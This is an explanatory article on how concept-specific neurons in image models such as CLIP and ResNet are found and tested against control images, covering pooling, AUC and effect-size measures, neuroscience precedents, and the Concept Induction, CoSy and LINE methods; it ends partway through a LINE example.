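# How concept-specific neurons in vision models are identified and tested against control images

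## What is a concept neuron, and what is it compared with?

A concept neuron is a single unit of a neural network that responds strongly to images of one thing a person can name, such as fire, mushrooms or a particular politician, and weakly to other images. The numbers inside an image model come without labels, so researchers look for units with a known meaning as a place to start when working out why the model gives the outputs it does. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) lists channel 363 in a late layer of the image model CLIP RN50x4 as a sailboat neuron. Whether that label is correct depends partly on how researchers get a single response from the channel, and much more on which other images they compare with the sailboat images.

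CLIP is an OpenAI model with two halves, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. It learned by matching captions to images across 400 million pairs from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

### From a channel to one number

The image half of the RN50x4 version is a scaled-up ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes a picture in layers. Each layer consists of channels. A channel is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the previous layer's output. This produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern appears.

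The layer that contains channel 363 has 2,560 channels. For an input of 288 by 288 pixels, each channel has a map of 9 by 9 positions, one for every 32 by 32 pixels, although each position draws on a much wider area of the picture. A step called ReLU has already replaced any negative values with zero. Training adjusted all the model's weights so that images would match captions. Nobody assigned channel 363 to boats, so researchers must find any meaning it has after training.

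Eighty-one numbers per image are awkward to compare, so researchers usually pool them into one by taking the average or the maximum (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*). The pooled number is the neuron's activation for that image, and this report uses "neuron" to mean the channel together with its pooling step.

The choice of pooling can change which of two images scores higher. Suppose one photograph contains a tiny sail, and the map is 3.0 at one position and zero at the other eighty. Its maximum is 3.0 and its mean is 0.04. A second photograph produces a faint 0.5 everywhere, so its maximum and mean are both 0.5. The first photograph scores six times as high as the second under max pooling, but less than a tenth as high under mean pooling. Bocini takes the maximum, while *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues,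 2024), a method for scoring descriptions of neurons, takes the mean. Either choice is defensible, but a result for channel 363 under one may not hold under the other.

### Concept images and control images

In Bocini's worked example, three ordinary sailboat photographs produce max-pooled activations of about 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 in channel 363. These numbers are uninformative on their own because the scale is arbitrary, and a neuron that gave 2.8 for every picture could not distinguish sailboats from anything else.

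Researchers therefore compare concept images with control images. Concept images are pictures that a researcher has chosen, or generated with a text-to-image model, to show the concept. Control images are either images without the concept or a general sample of images. Kopf and colleagues generate their concept images and typically take their controls from a balanced selection of photographs used to test an image classifier.

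The choice of control images largely determines how hard the test is. If the controls are kitchens, dogs and office chairs, a neuron that responds to water, open sky or white triangles may well pass for a sailboat neuron. Far fewer such neurons would pass if the controls were motorboats, windsurfers and empty harbours. A claim that a neuron is selective for sailboats is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the controls.

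### Measuring the difference

A toy example is enough to define the measures researchers use. In this example, a neuron gives activations of 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5 for four sailboat images, and 1.6, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.0 for four control images without sailboats. Some measures need a threshold above which the neuron counts as active, which is 1.0 here.

| Measure | Definition | Result on the toy set |
|---|---|---|
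| Hit rate | Share of concept images above the threshold | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| False alarm rate | Share of images without the concept above the threshold | 2 of 4 = 0.50 |
| Concept share | Share of all images above the threshold that show the concept | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| AUC | Probability that a random concept image activates the neuron more than a random control image | 14 of 16 pairs = 0.875 |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | Difference between the two mean activations, divided by their pooled standard deviation | 1.50 / 1.08 = 1.38 |

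The values in the top three rows all depend on the threshold. Raising it to 1.8 eliminates the false alarms and leaves the hit rate at 0.75. Raising it to 3.2 leaves only one image above the threshold. That image is a sailboat, so the concept share is 1.0, but the hit rate falls to 0.25 because the other three sailboats are below the threshold.

Concept share also depends on how many images of each kind the researcher includes. If the researcher uses ten copies of every control image, the neuron's responses, hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, but the images above the original threshold are now three sailboats and twenty controls, so the concept share drops from 0.60 to 0.13.

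Papers also name these measures inconsistently. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) calls the concept share precision and the hit rate recall, while *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls the concept share recall and the hit rate precision. Both usages are correct, because the papers differ in what they treat as the prediction. Gale and colleagues treat the neuron as a classifier, so its activation is the prediction and the content of the picture is the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction of what the neuron will do, so the activation is the truth.

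AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one concept image and one control image in which the concept image has the higher activation. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the toy set, the sailboats at 3.5, 3.0 and 2.0 are each higher than all four controls, and the one at 0.5 is higher than two, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875.

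Oikarinen and colleagues count a tie as half a win, whereas a tie adds nothing in the formula used by Kopf and colleagues. The difference usually matters little, but a dead neuron, which outputs zero for every image, scores 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

When the controls are a general sample, some of them may show the concept, which limits the AUC. If a fraction p of the controls contain it, even an ideal detector will score a concept image above one of those controls only half the time, so its AUC can be at most 1 − p/2. This limit is a negligible 0.995 for sailboats, which appear in perhaps 1% of control images, but it falls to 0.80 for sky, which appears in perhaps 40%.

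Effect size reflects how far apart the values are as well as their order. The sailboats average 2.25 and the controls 0.75, a difference of 1.50. To get the pooled standard deviation, one adds up the squared deviations of each group from its own mean (5.25 for the sailboats, 1.79 for the controls), divides by the total number of images minus two, and takes the square root, which gives 1.08.

Kopf and colleagues use a variant of Cohen's d that divides by the standard deviation of the controls alone. On the toy set it gives 1.94 instead of 1.38, so the two measures are not directly comparable. Cohen's d also depends on the number of controls, because the larger group has more weight in the pooled standard deviation. With ten copies of each control, it rises to about 2.0, while AUC stays at 0.875.

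A bigger response can also leave the effect size unchanged or even lower it. If the top sailboat image gave a response of 35 instead of 3.5, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the responses would not change. Cohen's d would fall to 0.80 because the outlier would increase the spread more than the difference between the means.

If both groups of activations follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the effect size and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Bocini uses this formula to convert an effect size into a selectivity score between 0 and 1. For the toy set it gives 0.84, close to the 0.875 found by counting pairs. An effect size of 3 gives an AUC of 0.98, so moving the groups further apart can raise AUC almost no further. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) found that AUC often reached this ceiling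 in *LINE*, a method that searches for the best description of a neuron, and they guided their search by the mean activation on concept images instead.

### Three claims in one phrase

Calling channel 363 a sailboat neuron could mean several things. The most modest claim is that the neuron is selective, meaning that it responds more to these sailboat images than to these control images. Every measure in the table is relevant to that claim.

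A stronger claim is specificity, which means that the sailboat itself drives the response, and not the water, the sky or the harbour that tends to come with it. (Statisticians use the same word for the share of negatives that a test correctly rejects, which is a different matter.)

The strongest claim is that "sailboat" is a good explanation of everything the neuron does. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a good explanation describes which inputs activate the neuron strongly and which do not, including kinds of input that were not tested.

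It is easy to slide from one to the next. Yan and colleagues give the common working rule as follows: a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify the concept. By that rule selectivity is all one needs. An invented neuron shows what the rule can let through. Suppose its typical activations are these:

| Images | Role in the test | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sailboats at sea | Concept images | 3.0 |
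| Kitchens, dogs, city streets | Control images | 0.2 |
| Open sea with no boat | Not in the test | 2.9 |
| Sailboat on a trailer in a car park | Not in the test | 0.3 |
| Striped awnings | Not in the test | 2.6 |

If the activations within each row stay close to the typical value, every sailboat image activates the neuron more strongly than every control image, and the AUC is 1, the highest possible value. The selectivity claim is true, and further testing with the same two kinds of image would not overturn it.

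The neuron is still not specific to sailboats. Removing the boat from the image barely changes the activation, while removing the sea and keeping the boat makes it collapse. The neuron responds to open water, which was in all of the concept images and none of the controls. "Sailboat" also fails as an explanation, because it would lead a reader to expect a strong response to the boat in the car park and none to the empty sea. Changing the word to "open water" would fix most of this but would still leave out the awnings, which have nothing to do with the sea and no one would have thought to include.

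Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical case where the same confusion would do harm. A chest X-ray model predicts pneumonia, apparently relying on a neuron labeled "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to hospital-specific markings. A clinician who trusted the label could choose the wrong treatment.

For this reason, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that a concept inferred from a neuron's most activating images is only a hypothesis, which may reflect biases in the image collection and needs a separate experiment to test it. For example, the images that most activated neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, suggested two descriptions, small round beards and a curly dense coat. Both features were in the original images, so those images alone could not show which one mattered. Ji and colleagues then generated new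 pictures from each phrase. Pictures of curly coats activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, and pictures of round beards at a rate of only 0.26. The experiment is good evidence against the beard description, but weaker evidence that the coat alone is responsible, because a generated picture of a curly coat will usually include a whole dog.

An explanation can also be too narrow even when the concept does drive the neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, an article on the same CLIP model, describes many of the model's neurons as multi-faceted, meaning they respond to several distinct kinds of input. Neuron 1330 responds to pictures of piggy banks and also to the written string "$$$". Someone who compared its responses to piggy banks and ordinary photographs could find it highly selective, and could confirm with edited images that the piggy bank caused the response, but "piggy bank" would still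 be too narrow a description. If the controls were dollar signs, the same neuron might not look selective for piggy banks. OpenAI calls it the finance neuron, which covers both cases. Whether that word is too broad depends on how the neuron responds to a tax form or the front of a bank.

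## How are candidate neurons screened with concept and control images?

The CLIP layer that contains the sailboat neuron has 2,559 other channels, far too many to study one by one, so researchers search in two passes. The first, called pre-screening, quickly checks many neurons and keeps those whose responses distinguish a set of concept images from a set of control images. The second tests the remaining neurons more carefully, ideally on images that weren't used to select them. Neuroscientists developed a version of this method for the human brain long before anyone applied it to CLIP.

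### Two sessions at the bedside

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported on eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes also recorded neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. A recording session lasted about half an hour, long enough to show only about ninety pictures. A neuron that responds to one particular actress would probably show no response if the researchers chose those pictures without knowing to include her.

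The researchers therefore split the search in two. In a screening session, usually early in the morning, a patient saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the researchers had added after interviewing the patient. They analysed the recordings straight away and noted every picture that had driven at least one unit. (A unit is a series of spikes that the researchers attribute to one neuron, or to several neighbouring neurons whose signals they cannot separate.)

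The testing session followed as soon as possible, because recording conditions can change within a few hours and the electrodes may lose a neuron. The researchers showed three to eight views of each person or object that had produced a response. A testing session had 89 pictures on average, covering about 14 people or objects, and the patient saw each picture six times, for one second each time.

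A unit counted as responsive if, for at least one picture, its median spike count between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the average baseline count by more than five standard deviations. Of the 993 units, 132 were responsive, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to one photograph, the researchers calculated an AUC with all the pictures of that person as concept images and the other pictures in the session as controls. They then drew 99 random sets with the same number of pictures and calculated an AUC for each. If the AUC for the real set was higher than all 99, they called the unit invariant. Fifty-one units met this criterion: 38 responded to individual people, 6 to landmarks, 5 to animals and 2 to kinds of food. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median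 of 0.94.

The best-known unit responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the other 80 pictures, for an AUC of 1.00. Those 80 controls included photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, and the AUC would have been lower if the researchers had treated these as concept images. They defined the concept more broadly for another unit, which responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. They counted the two buildings as one landmark because the patient thought both were the Opera House. Both choices are reasonable, but the AUC depends on them, and researchers studying an image model have no patient to ask which images belong to a concept.

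The paper's supplement, Quian Quiroga and colleagues' *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, mentions a weakness in the second session: every picture that had driven a unit during screening appeared again during testing, so the test images were only partly new. This probably matters little. Suppose a unit responds reliably to one of seven photographs of an actress, and its responses to the other six are randomly distributed among its responses to the controls. The first photograph draws a stronger response than every control, and the others draw a stronger response than half of the controls on average, so the expected AUC is (1 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or about 0.57. With only three photographs it would be 0.67, which is still below the lowest AUC among the 51 invariant units.

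A more serious limit is that researchers can show each patient only a small number of pictures. If a cell responded to only one of 10,000 people and things that a patient could recognise, a set of 94 pictures would include the right one only about 1% of the time. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reasoned similarly that, because they had found effective pictures so quickly, each cell might well represent more than one class of images. Some of their units support this. One that preferred the Tower of Pisa also responded to the Eiffel Tower, and a second Aniston unit also responded to a similar-looking actress from the same television series.

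### The same search in an image model

Gabriel Kreiman, one of the authors of the 2005 paper, later supervised the thesis in which Bocini studied CLIP. An image model removes most of the practical difficulties of the hospital. Its neurons stay where they are, they give the same activation every time they receive the same image, and a researcher can record all of them at once for as many images as needed. The full procedure has six steps:

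1. Choose a concept, such as sailboats.
2. Collect concept images and control images, and check by eye that the concept appears in the first set and not in the second.
3. Run every image through the model and record one pooled activation for each neuron.
4. Score how well each neuron's activations separate the two sets.
5. Rank the neurons and keep those above a cut-off.
6. Test the remaining neurons on held-out images.

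Steps 3 to 5 take a computer very little time because sixty images and 2,560 channels produce only 153,600 activations, and scoring them is simple arithmetic. Step 2 involves most of the human work and most of the ways to get a misleading answer.

Bocini scraped concept images from the web, 30 per concept by default, and checked by hand that each one belonged to the topic. The images were meant to vary in presentation, context and visual characteristics. Bocini also describes control sets that match the concept images in visual complexity. If the mushroom images showed a cluttered forest floor and the controls had plain backgrounds, a neuron that responds to any kind of fine detail could be mistaken for a mushroom neuron.

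Each neuron then receives a selectivity score:

S = Φ(J·d/√2), where J = 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

Φ(d/√2) is the usual conversion from effect size to AUC. J, a correction named after the statistician Larry Hedges, shrinks the effect size because estimates from small samples are too large on average. n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of concept and control images. J is 0.90 with five images in each set and 0.987 with 30 in each, so the correction hardly matters at Bocini's default size.

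The conversion from d to AUC is exact if the activations for concept images and control images are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen concept image has a higher activation than a randomly chosen control image. The difference between their activations, concept minus control, is also normally distributed. Its mean is the gap between the two group means, and its standard deviation is σ√2 because the two variances add. The probability that this difference is positive is Φ(gap/(σ√2)), which equals Φ(d/√2) because d is the gap divided by σ.

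Bocini's thesis omits details needed to judge the screen, including the cut-off for keeping a neuron, the number of concepts tried, and the number and content of the control images. It is also unclear whether Bocini reused the pre-screening images for the final scores. Pre-screening was only one basis for selecting neurons, alongside earlier literature and a deliberate spread across categories.

The thesis also describes the controls in two ways that may not agree. The account of the data refers to matched control sets, but the formal definition of S counts every image in the evaluation set outside the concept as a control. If the evaluation set pools the images for all ten concepts in the study, the controls for the sailboat neuron are largely images of fires, puppies, mushrooms and Donald Trump. Sailboats would be much easier to distinguish from these than from motorboats and empty harbours.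 Anyone repeating the screen would have to look for these details in the code, which Bocini published separately.

All ten neurons have an S of 0.999 or 1.000. An S of 0.999 corresponds to an effect size of about 4.4. The Trump neuron's effect size is 8.36, so its average activation for pictures of Trump is more than eight pooled standard deviations above its average for controls. The scores alone cannot show whether a gap that large comes from an exceptionally selective neuron, from controls that have almost nothing in common with the concept images, or from both.

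### A worked screen

Suppose a researcher has 30 sailboat images and 30 control images. A candidate neuron's activations average 2.0 on the sailboats and 0.5 on the controls, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both sets.

The effect size is (2.0 − 0.5)/0.6 = 2.5. J is 1 − 3/231 = 0.987, so S is Φ(0.987 × 2.5/√2) = Φ(1.745), or about 0.96.

Calculating a hit rate also requires a threshold. Bocini sets it at the 95th percentile of the control activations, so 5% of controls exceed it, and uses it to help decide which images human raters will judge. If the control activations are normally distributed, the threshold in this example is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 1.49. The sailboat average is 0.86 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives a hit rate of about 80%, or 24 of the 30 sailboats.

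Both results would vary if the researcher repeated the screen with new images. If the means and standard deviations above are the true ones, S would be between about 0.94 and 0.98 in roughly two-thirds of repeats. The corresponding range for the hit rate is much wider, from about 0.67 to 0.93, partly because the 95th percentile of only 30 control images depends on the two or three highest activations, so a single unusual control can move the threshold considerably. Even S is too variable for a strict cut-off. If the researcher kept only neurons with an S of at least 0.95, this one would be excluded in nearly a third of repeats.

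The example also assumes that control activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. About 20% of that distribution is below zero, which is impossible after the ReLU step. Setting those activations to zero leaves the order of the images almost unchanged, so the true AUC also barely changes. But it raises the control mean and reduces the spread, which increases S from 0.960 to 0.965. The error is harmless here but could be larger for a neuron that outputs zero for most controls and very high values for a few. Counting pairs directly would avoid it.

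### Starting from the neuron

The six-step procedure starts with a concept and looks for neurons. Concept Induction, a method from a group at Kansas State University, instead starts with the neurons, giving each one a label and then testing that label on new images. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues applied the method to a network they had trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have marked the objects in each picture. They studied the 64 neurons in a layer near the network's output.

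Researchers first recorded each neuron's activations on 1,370 photographs. Following the rule in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), they used images that reached at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation as positive examples and images at or below 20% as negative examples. A program called ECII then searched a hierarchy of about two million categories, derived from Wikipedia, for the category or combination of categories that best separated the two groups, based on the objects marked in the images. The coverage score of a category or combination is the share of all examples, positive and negative, that it sorts correctly.

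ECII labelled neuron 60 "paper towels, jar" with almost perfect coverage (0.999), but none of the new images that Dalal and colleagues retrieved for those words activated the neuron. With two million categories to choose from, ECII can easily find a combination that fits the original examples by accident, so the second pass is essential.

For that pass, the researchers searched Google Images for each label and downloaded up to 200 results, which they call target images. The only filters they report are file format and minimum size, so what counted as an example of the concept depended largely on the search results. They used the images retrieved for all the other labels as controls. They checked each label with 80% of the images and held back 20% for a statistical test.

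For neuron 1, labelled "crosswalk", the search produced 233 images, and Dalal and colleagues used 186 of them to check the label. The neuron was active for 165 of the 186 (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the controls. They confirm a label if more than 80% of its target images activate the neuron, regardless of how often other images do. They acknowledge that the 80% threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

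A Mann–Whitney U test then compared the 47 remaining crosswalk images with the controls. The test ranks all the images by activation and estimates how likely the target images would be to rank so much higher than the controls by chance. Its statistic, U, is the number of target–control pairs in which the target image has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the AUC, so the test in effect checks whether the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The crosswalk neuron passed easily, with mean activations of 4.17 on target images and 0.67 on controls.

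Fourteen of the 64 neurons output zero for every image. Of the other 50, Dalal and colleagues confirmed 20, and 19 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and a different collection of scene photographs, SUN2012, using up to 100 web images per label. They confirmed 32 of 64 neurons at the 80% level, and 29 of the 32 passed the test. The 32 neurons have only 24 different labels, and six of them are labelled "snowy mountain".

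### The snowy mountain neuron

One of those six, neuron 0, was active for 95.0% of the snowy mountain images, but also for 52.6% of the images without that label. How poor a detector that makes it depends on how "active" is defined.

Sen Sarma and colleagues do not give the activation threshold used for these percentages, but it must be below 0.23, judging by their results on held-out images. Neuron 0 was active for 53% of the non-target images in that set, so the median activation on those images, 0.23, must be above the threshold. The median on snowy mountains was 5.99, about 26 times as high. Many of the supposed false alarms are therefore tiny activations, and the neuron separates the two groups much better than the percentages suggest. The reported test statistic, with 20 target images and about 630 others, implies an AUC of about 0.9.

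The ADE20K results have the same problem. Dalal and colleagues describe their percentages in one place as the share of images that activate a neuron above 80% of its maximum, but their breakdown by threshold lists the same percentages for activations above zero.

Some of the non-target images for neuron 0 may also show snowy mountains, because another neuron in the same study has the label "snow, mountain", and an image search for those words will return much the same pictures. If these were among the controls, they would raise the false alarm rate and lower the AUC. They could not explain the whole 52.6%, since they would come from only one of more than twenty labels.

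With a threshold so close to zero, the 80% rule can favour the wrong neurons, as a comparison of six of them shows:

| Collection and neuron | Label | Target images active | Other images active | Label confirmed | Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, 1 | Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | Yes | Passed |
| ADE20K, 23 | Fire escape | 61.1% | 18.3% | No | Not run |
| ADE20K, 43 | Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | Yes | Passed |
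| ADE20K, 0 | Building | 89.0% | 72.3% | Yes | Failed |
| SUN2012, 0 | Snowy mountain | 95.0% | 52.6% | Yes | Passed |
| SUN2012, 28 | Cars | 97.5% | 72.8% | Yes | Failed |

The central reservation neuron (named for the strip between the two sides of a highway) was active for 85.0% of the images retrieved for other labels, so it would have met the 80% threshold even with a typical wrong label. The fire escape neuron failed to meet the threshold, although its two percentages differ by 43 points, compared with about 11 for the central reservation neuron.

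Raising the activation threshold excludes many non-target images. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) counted how often non-target images exceeded various fractions of a neuron's maximum activation. For the central reservation neuron, 19.7% of the non-target Google images were above 40% of the maximum, as were 14.9% of the non-target images from ADE20K itself. In the fuller breakdown by Dalal and colleagues, the Google figure falls from 85.0% at any activation above zero to 58.0% at a fifth of the maximum and 2.9% at three-fifths. However, they report the percentage of target images only for activations above zero. A higher threshold must also exclude some images of genuine central reservations, and readers cannot tell which threshold would work best without knowing how many.

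The Mann–Whitney test doesn't use a threshold. The "cars" neuron failed it despite a hit rate of 97.5%, as its activations were barely higher on cars than on other pictures (means of 1.66 and 1.59). But a neuron can pass even if its activations only weakly separate concept images from controls. The SUN2012 neuron labelled "pole, handrail" passed with a p-value of 0.027, although its AUC was only about 0.64. With 630 controls, even a weak preference can be statistically significant. The neuron in the worked example separates the images much better, with an AUC of 0.96, but both neurons would count as successes in their respective screens.

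Nor can the procedure choose between competing labels. Dalal and colleagues also labelled the ADE20K neurons with CLIP-Dissect, a program that uses CLIP to match neurons to words, and with the language model GPT-4. Neuron 3 received three labels:

| Source of label | Label for neuron 3 | Target images active | Other images active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | Night table | 90.4% | 56.7% |
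| CLIP-Dissect | Dresser | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 | Bedroom | 97.6% | 63.0% |

All three labels passed the 80% threshold and the Mann–Whitney test. Night tables and dressers are usually in bedrooms, so the neuron could be responding to any of the three, or to beds. The results are good evidence that neuron 3 responds to something common in pictures of bedrooms, but they don't show what it is.

### Filtering neurons before naming them

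Concept Induction looks for a label for every neuron that responds to any image, including neurons that may have no clear function. Ji and colleagues, who also take their design from neuroscience, add a filter that doesn't require a concept. They run a large general collection of images through the model and divide the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations by the median. A high ratio means that the neuron responds far more to some images than to a typical one. For each neuron above a chosen cut-off, they use the 20 images that activate it most to propose labels, then test those labels on newly generated images.

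The filter is sensible and takes little computation, but it has two weaknesses. The ratio is undefined when the median is zero, which is common after a ReLU. The ADE20K crosswalk neuron, for example, had a median of exactly zero on its control images. The filter can also miss neurons that respond to something rare. Ji and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. The 99th percentile of those 50,000 activations is roughly the 500th highest. If a neuron responded strongly to all 50 images of one class and weakly to everything else, its 99th percentile would be one of the weak responses, so it could fail the filter despite being perfectly selective for the class.

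## How is a written explanation of a neuron scored against control images?

As in Concept Induction, a program starts with a neuron and proposes a phrase to explain it. A benchmark then measures whether images that match the phrase activate the neuron more than control images do. A web search returns usable images for "crosswalk", but the program may propose a phrase such as "bathroom fixture" or "curved shape", for which nobody has collected a set of images.

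Developers of these programs used to grade them in different ways. Some tested only output neurons, for which the correct answer is the class name. Others compared the program's phrase with people's descriptions of the neuron's most activating images, which reveals little about how the neuron responds to other images. Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy (Concept Synthesis) to score any phrase for any neuron in the same way.

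### From a phrase to a score

First, a text-to-image model generates images of what the phrase describes. Kopf and colleagues generate 50 images per phrase with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a freely available model. For networks trained on ImageNet, the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the phrase.

The network under study then processes these images and the control images, and average pooling gives one activation per image. The controls are the validation images from the dataset the network was trained on (50,000 photographs for ImageNet).

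Finally, two measures compare the activations a on the n control images with the activations b on the m generated images:

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / s, where s = √(Σ(a − mean of a)² / (n − 1))

The mean activation difference (MAD) is the variant of Cohen's d that uses only the controls' standard deviation. A phrase unrelated to the neuron should give an AUC near 0.5 and a MAD near 0.

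### Checks on neurons with known labels

The method depends on networks responding to a generated image of a coffee mug much as they would to a photograph of one. Kopf and colleagues tested this on three convolutional ImageNet classifiers and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For 50 classes per network, they compared the activations of the class's output neuron on real photographs and on images generated from the class name. The median activation was slightly higher for generated images, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied between classes.

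They then scored each of 50 output neurons twice, once with its true class name and once with a randomly chosen one:

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, true label, target class removed from controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | 6.59 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | 7.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | 8.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 14.70 |

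The last column is included because the controls for a coffee mug neuron contain 50 real photographs of coffee mugs. Removing them left the true-label AUCs unchanged to two decimal places. This is unsurprising, since 50 images in 50,000 can lower an ideal detector's AUC only to 0.9995.

MAD rose more noticeably because the target photographs had increased the variance of the controls. If these photographs activate the neuron as strongly as the generated images do, putting them back as a fraction p = 0.001 of the controls hardly changes the control mean but multiplies the control variance by about 1 + pΔ², where Δ is the MAD without them. The MAD should therefore fall to about Δ/√(1 + pΔ²). This gives 13.3 for ViT-B/16 and 6.45 for ResNet18, both close to the reported values, which is some further evidence that real and generated images of a class have similar effects.

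The random labels have an average AUC close to 0.5, but individual scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. If the 50 generated images behaved like 50 random controls, the standard deviation would be only about 1/√(12 × 50), or 0.04. The scores probably vary more because pictures of the same thing resemble one another, so a neuron tends to rank them all high or all low. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random label in six will get an AUC above 0.7. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a single neuron's label is right, even though a standard significance test on 50 images would give a very small p-value.

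The image generator's random seed matters much less. Across ten seeds and six classes, the average AUC was 0.998, and the lowest class average, for beer bottles, was 0.992.

All these checks use output neurons, which are trained to match class names. A neuron in an earlier layer may not match any phrase. A random class is also usually very different from the correct one, so the checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from a clearly wrong one, which is much easier than distinguishing it from a similar but incorrect one. Zaigrajew and colleagues' examples include a neuron in ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, that has an AUC of 0.99 for both "geyser" and "fountains".

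### The 2024 benchmark

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare programs that find their phrases in quite different ways:

- MILAN writes a free description with a captioning model that learned from people's descriptions of image regions. It looks for wording that fits the regions where the neuron is most active but that people would seldom use for other neurons.
- FALCON crops the most activating images to the regions that matter and uses CLIP to match them with captions from a very large collection. It then removes concepts that also match weakly activating images.
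- CLIP-Dissect starts with a word list, here 20,000 common English words plus the dataset's class names, and chooses the word that CLIP matches best to the neuron's most activating images.
- INVERT starts with a labelled set of images and chooses the label, or logical combination of labels, whose images give the highest AUC against the rest. The benchmark limited it to single labels.

They tested three of the programs on 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Two of the networks had learned from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and the others from ImageNet. DINO, a vision transformer, had learned without class labels. Each cell below gives the average AUC, followed by the average MAD:

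| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
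| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four networks and ties on a fifth, but Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that it has an advantage because it chooses labels by maximising AUC, and the benchmark then scores them by AUC. INVERT searches labelled photographs and CoSy generates new pictures, but a label that separates one set well will often separate the other too. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect is ahead on five of the six networks. Some of the gaps are too small to matter, such as the one between 0.96 and 0.95 on the ImageNet ResNet50, which is within one standard error for 50 neurons.

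MILAN scores much closer to chance, though not always at it. Its score of 0.65 on the Places365 ResNet50 is almost four standard errors above 0.5, so some of its descriptions must contain useful information. Many of its descriptions were phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which are hard to draw.

In a separate test, Kopf and colleagues scored all four programs on neurons from several layers of ResNet18. Scores were generally lower in the earlier layers, with the clearest difference in MAD, and MILAN and FALCON had AUCs near 0.5. FALCON normally explains only neurons that meet strict criteria, which would have left 7, 5 and 15 neurons in the three layers where it could run. The researchers switched those criteria off to get a random sample, so the main comparison includes neurons that FALCON would normally skip. Early neurons tend to detect simple features such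 as colours and textures, but the programs often named them after more complex things.

### LINE and the size of its gains

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose phrases from existing lists. LINE, the 2026 method from Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses generated images to search for better phrases and to test them. It first ranks the 1,000 ImageNet class names by the neuron's average activation on real photographs of each class. The five best names and five random ones go on a scoreboard, where they get new scores based on generated images. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given the scoreboard and proposes another phrase. SDXL then generates five images of that phrase, and the neuron's mean activation on them becomes the phrase's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best phrases. LINE returns the phrase with the highest score.

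For one neuron in a ResNet50 trained on Places365, the highest-scoring initial explanations were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66.
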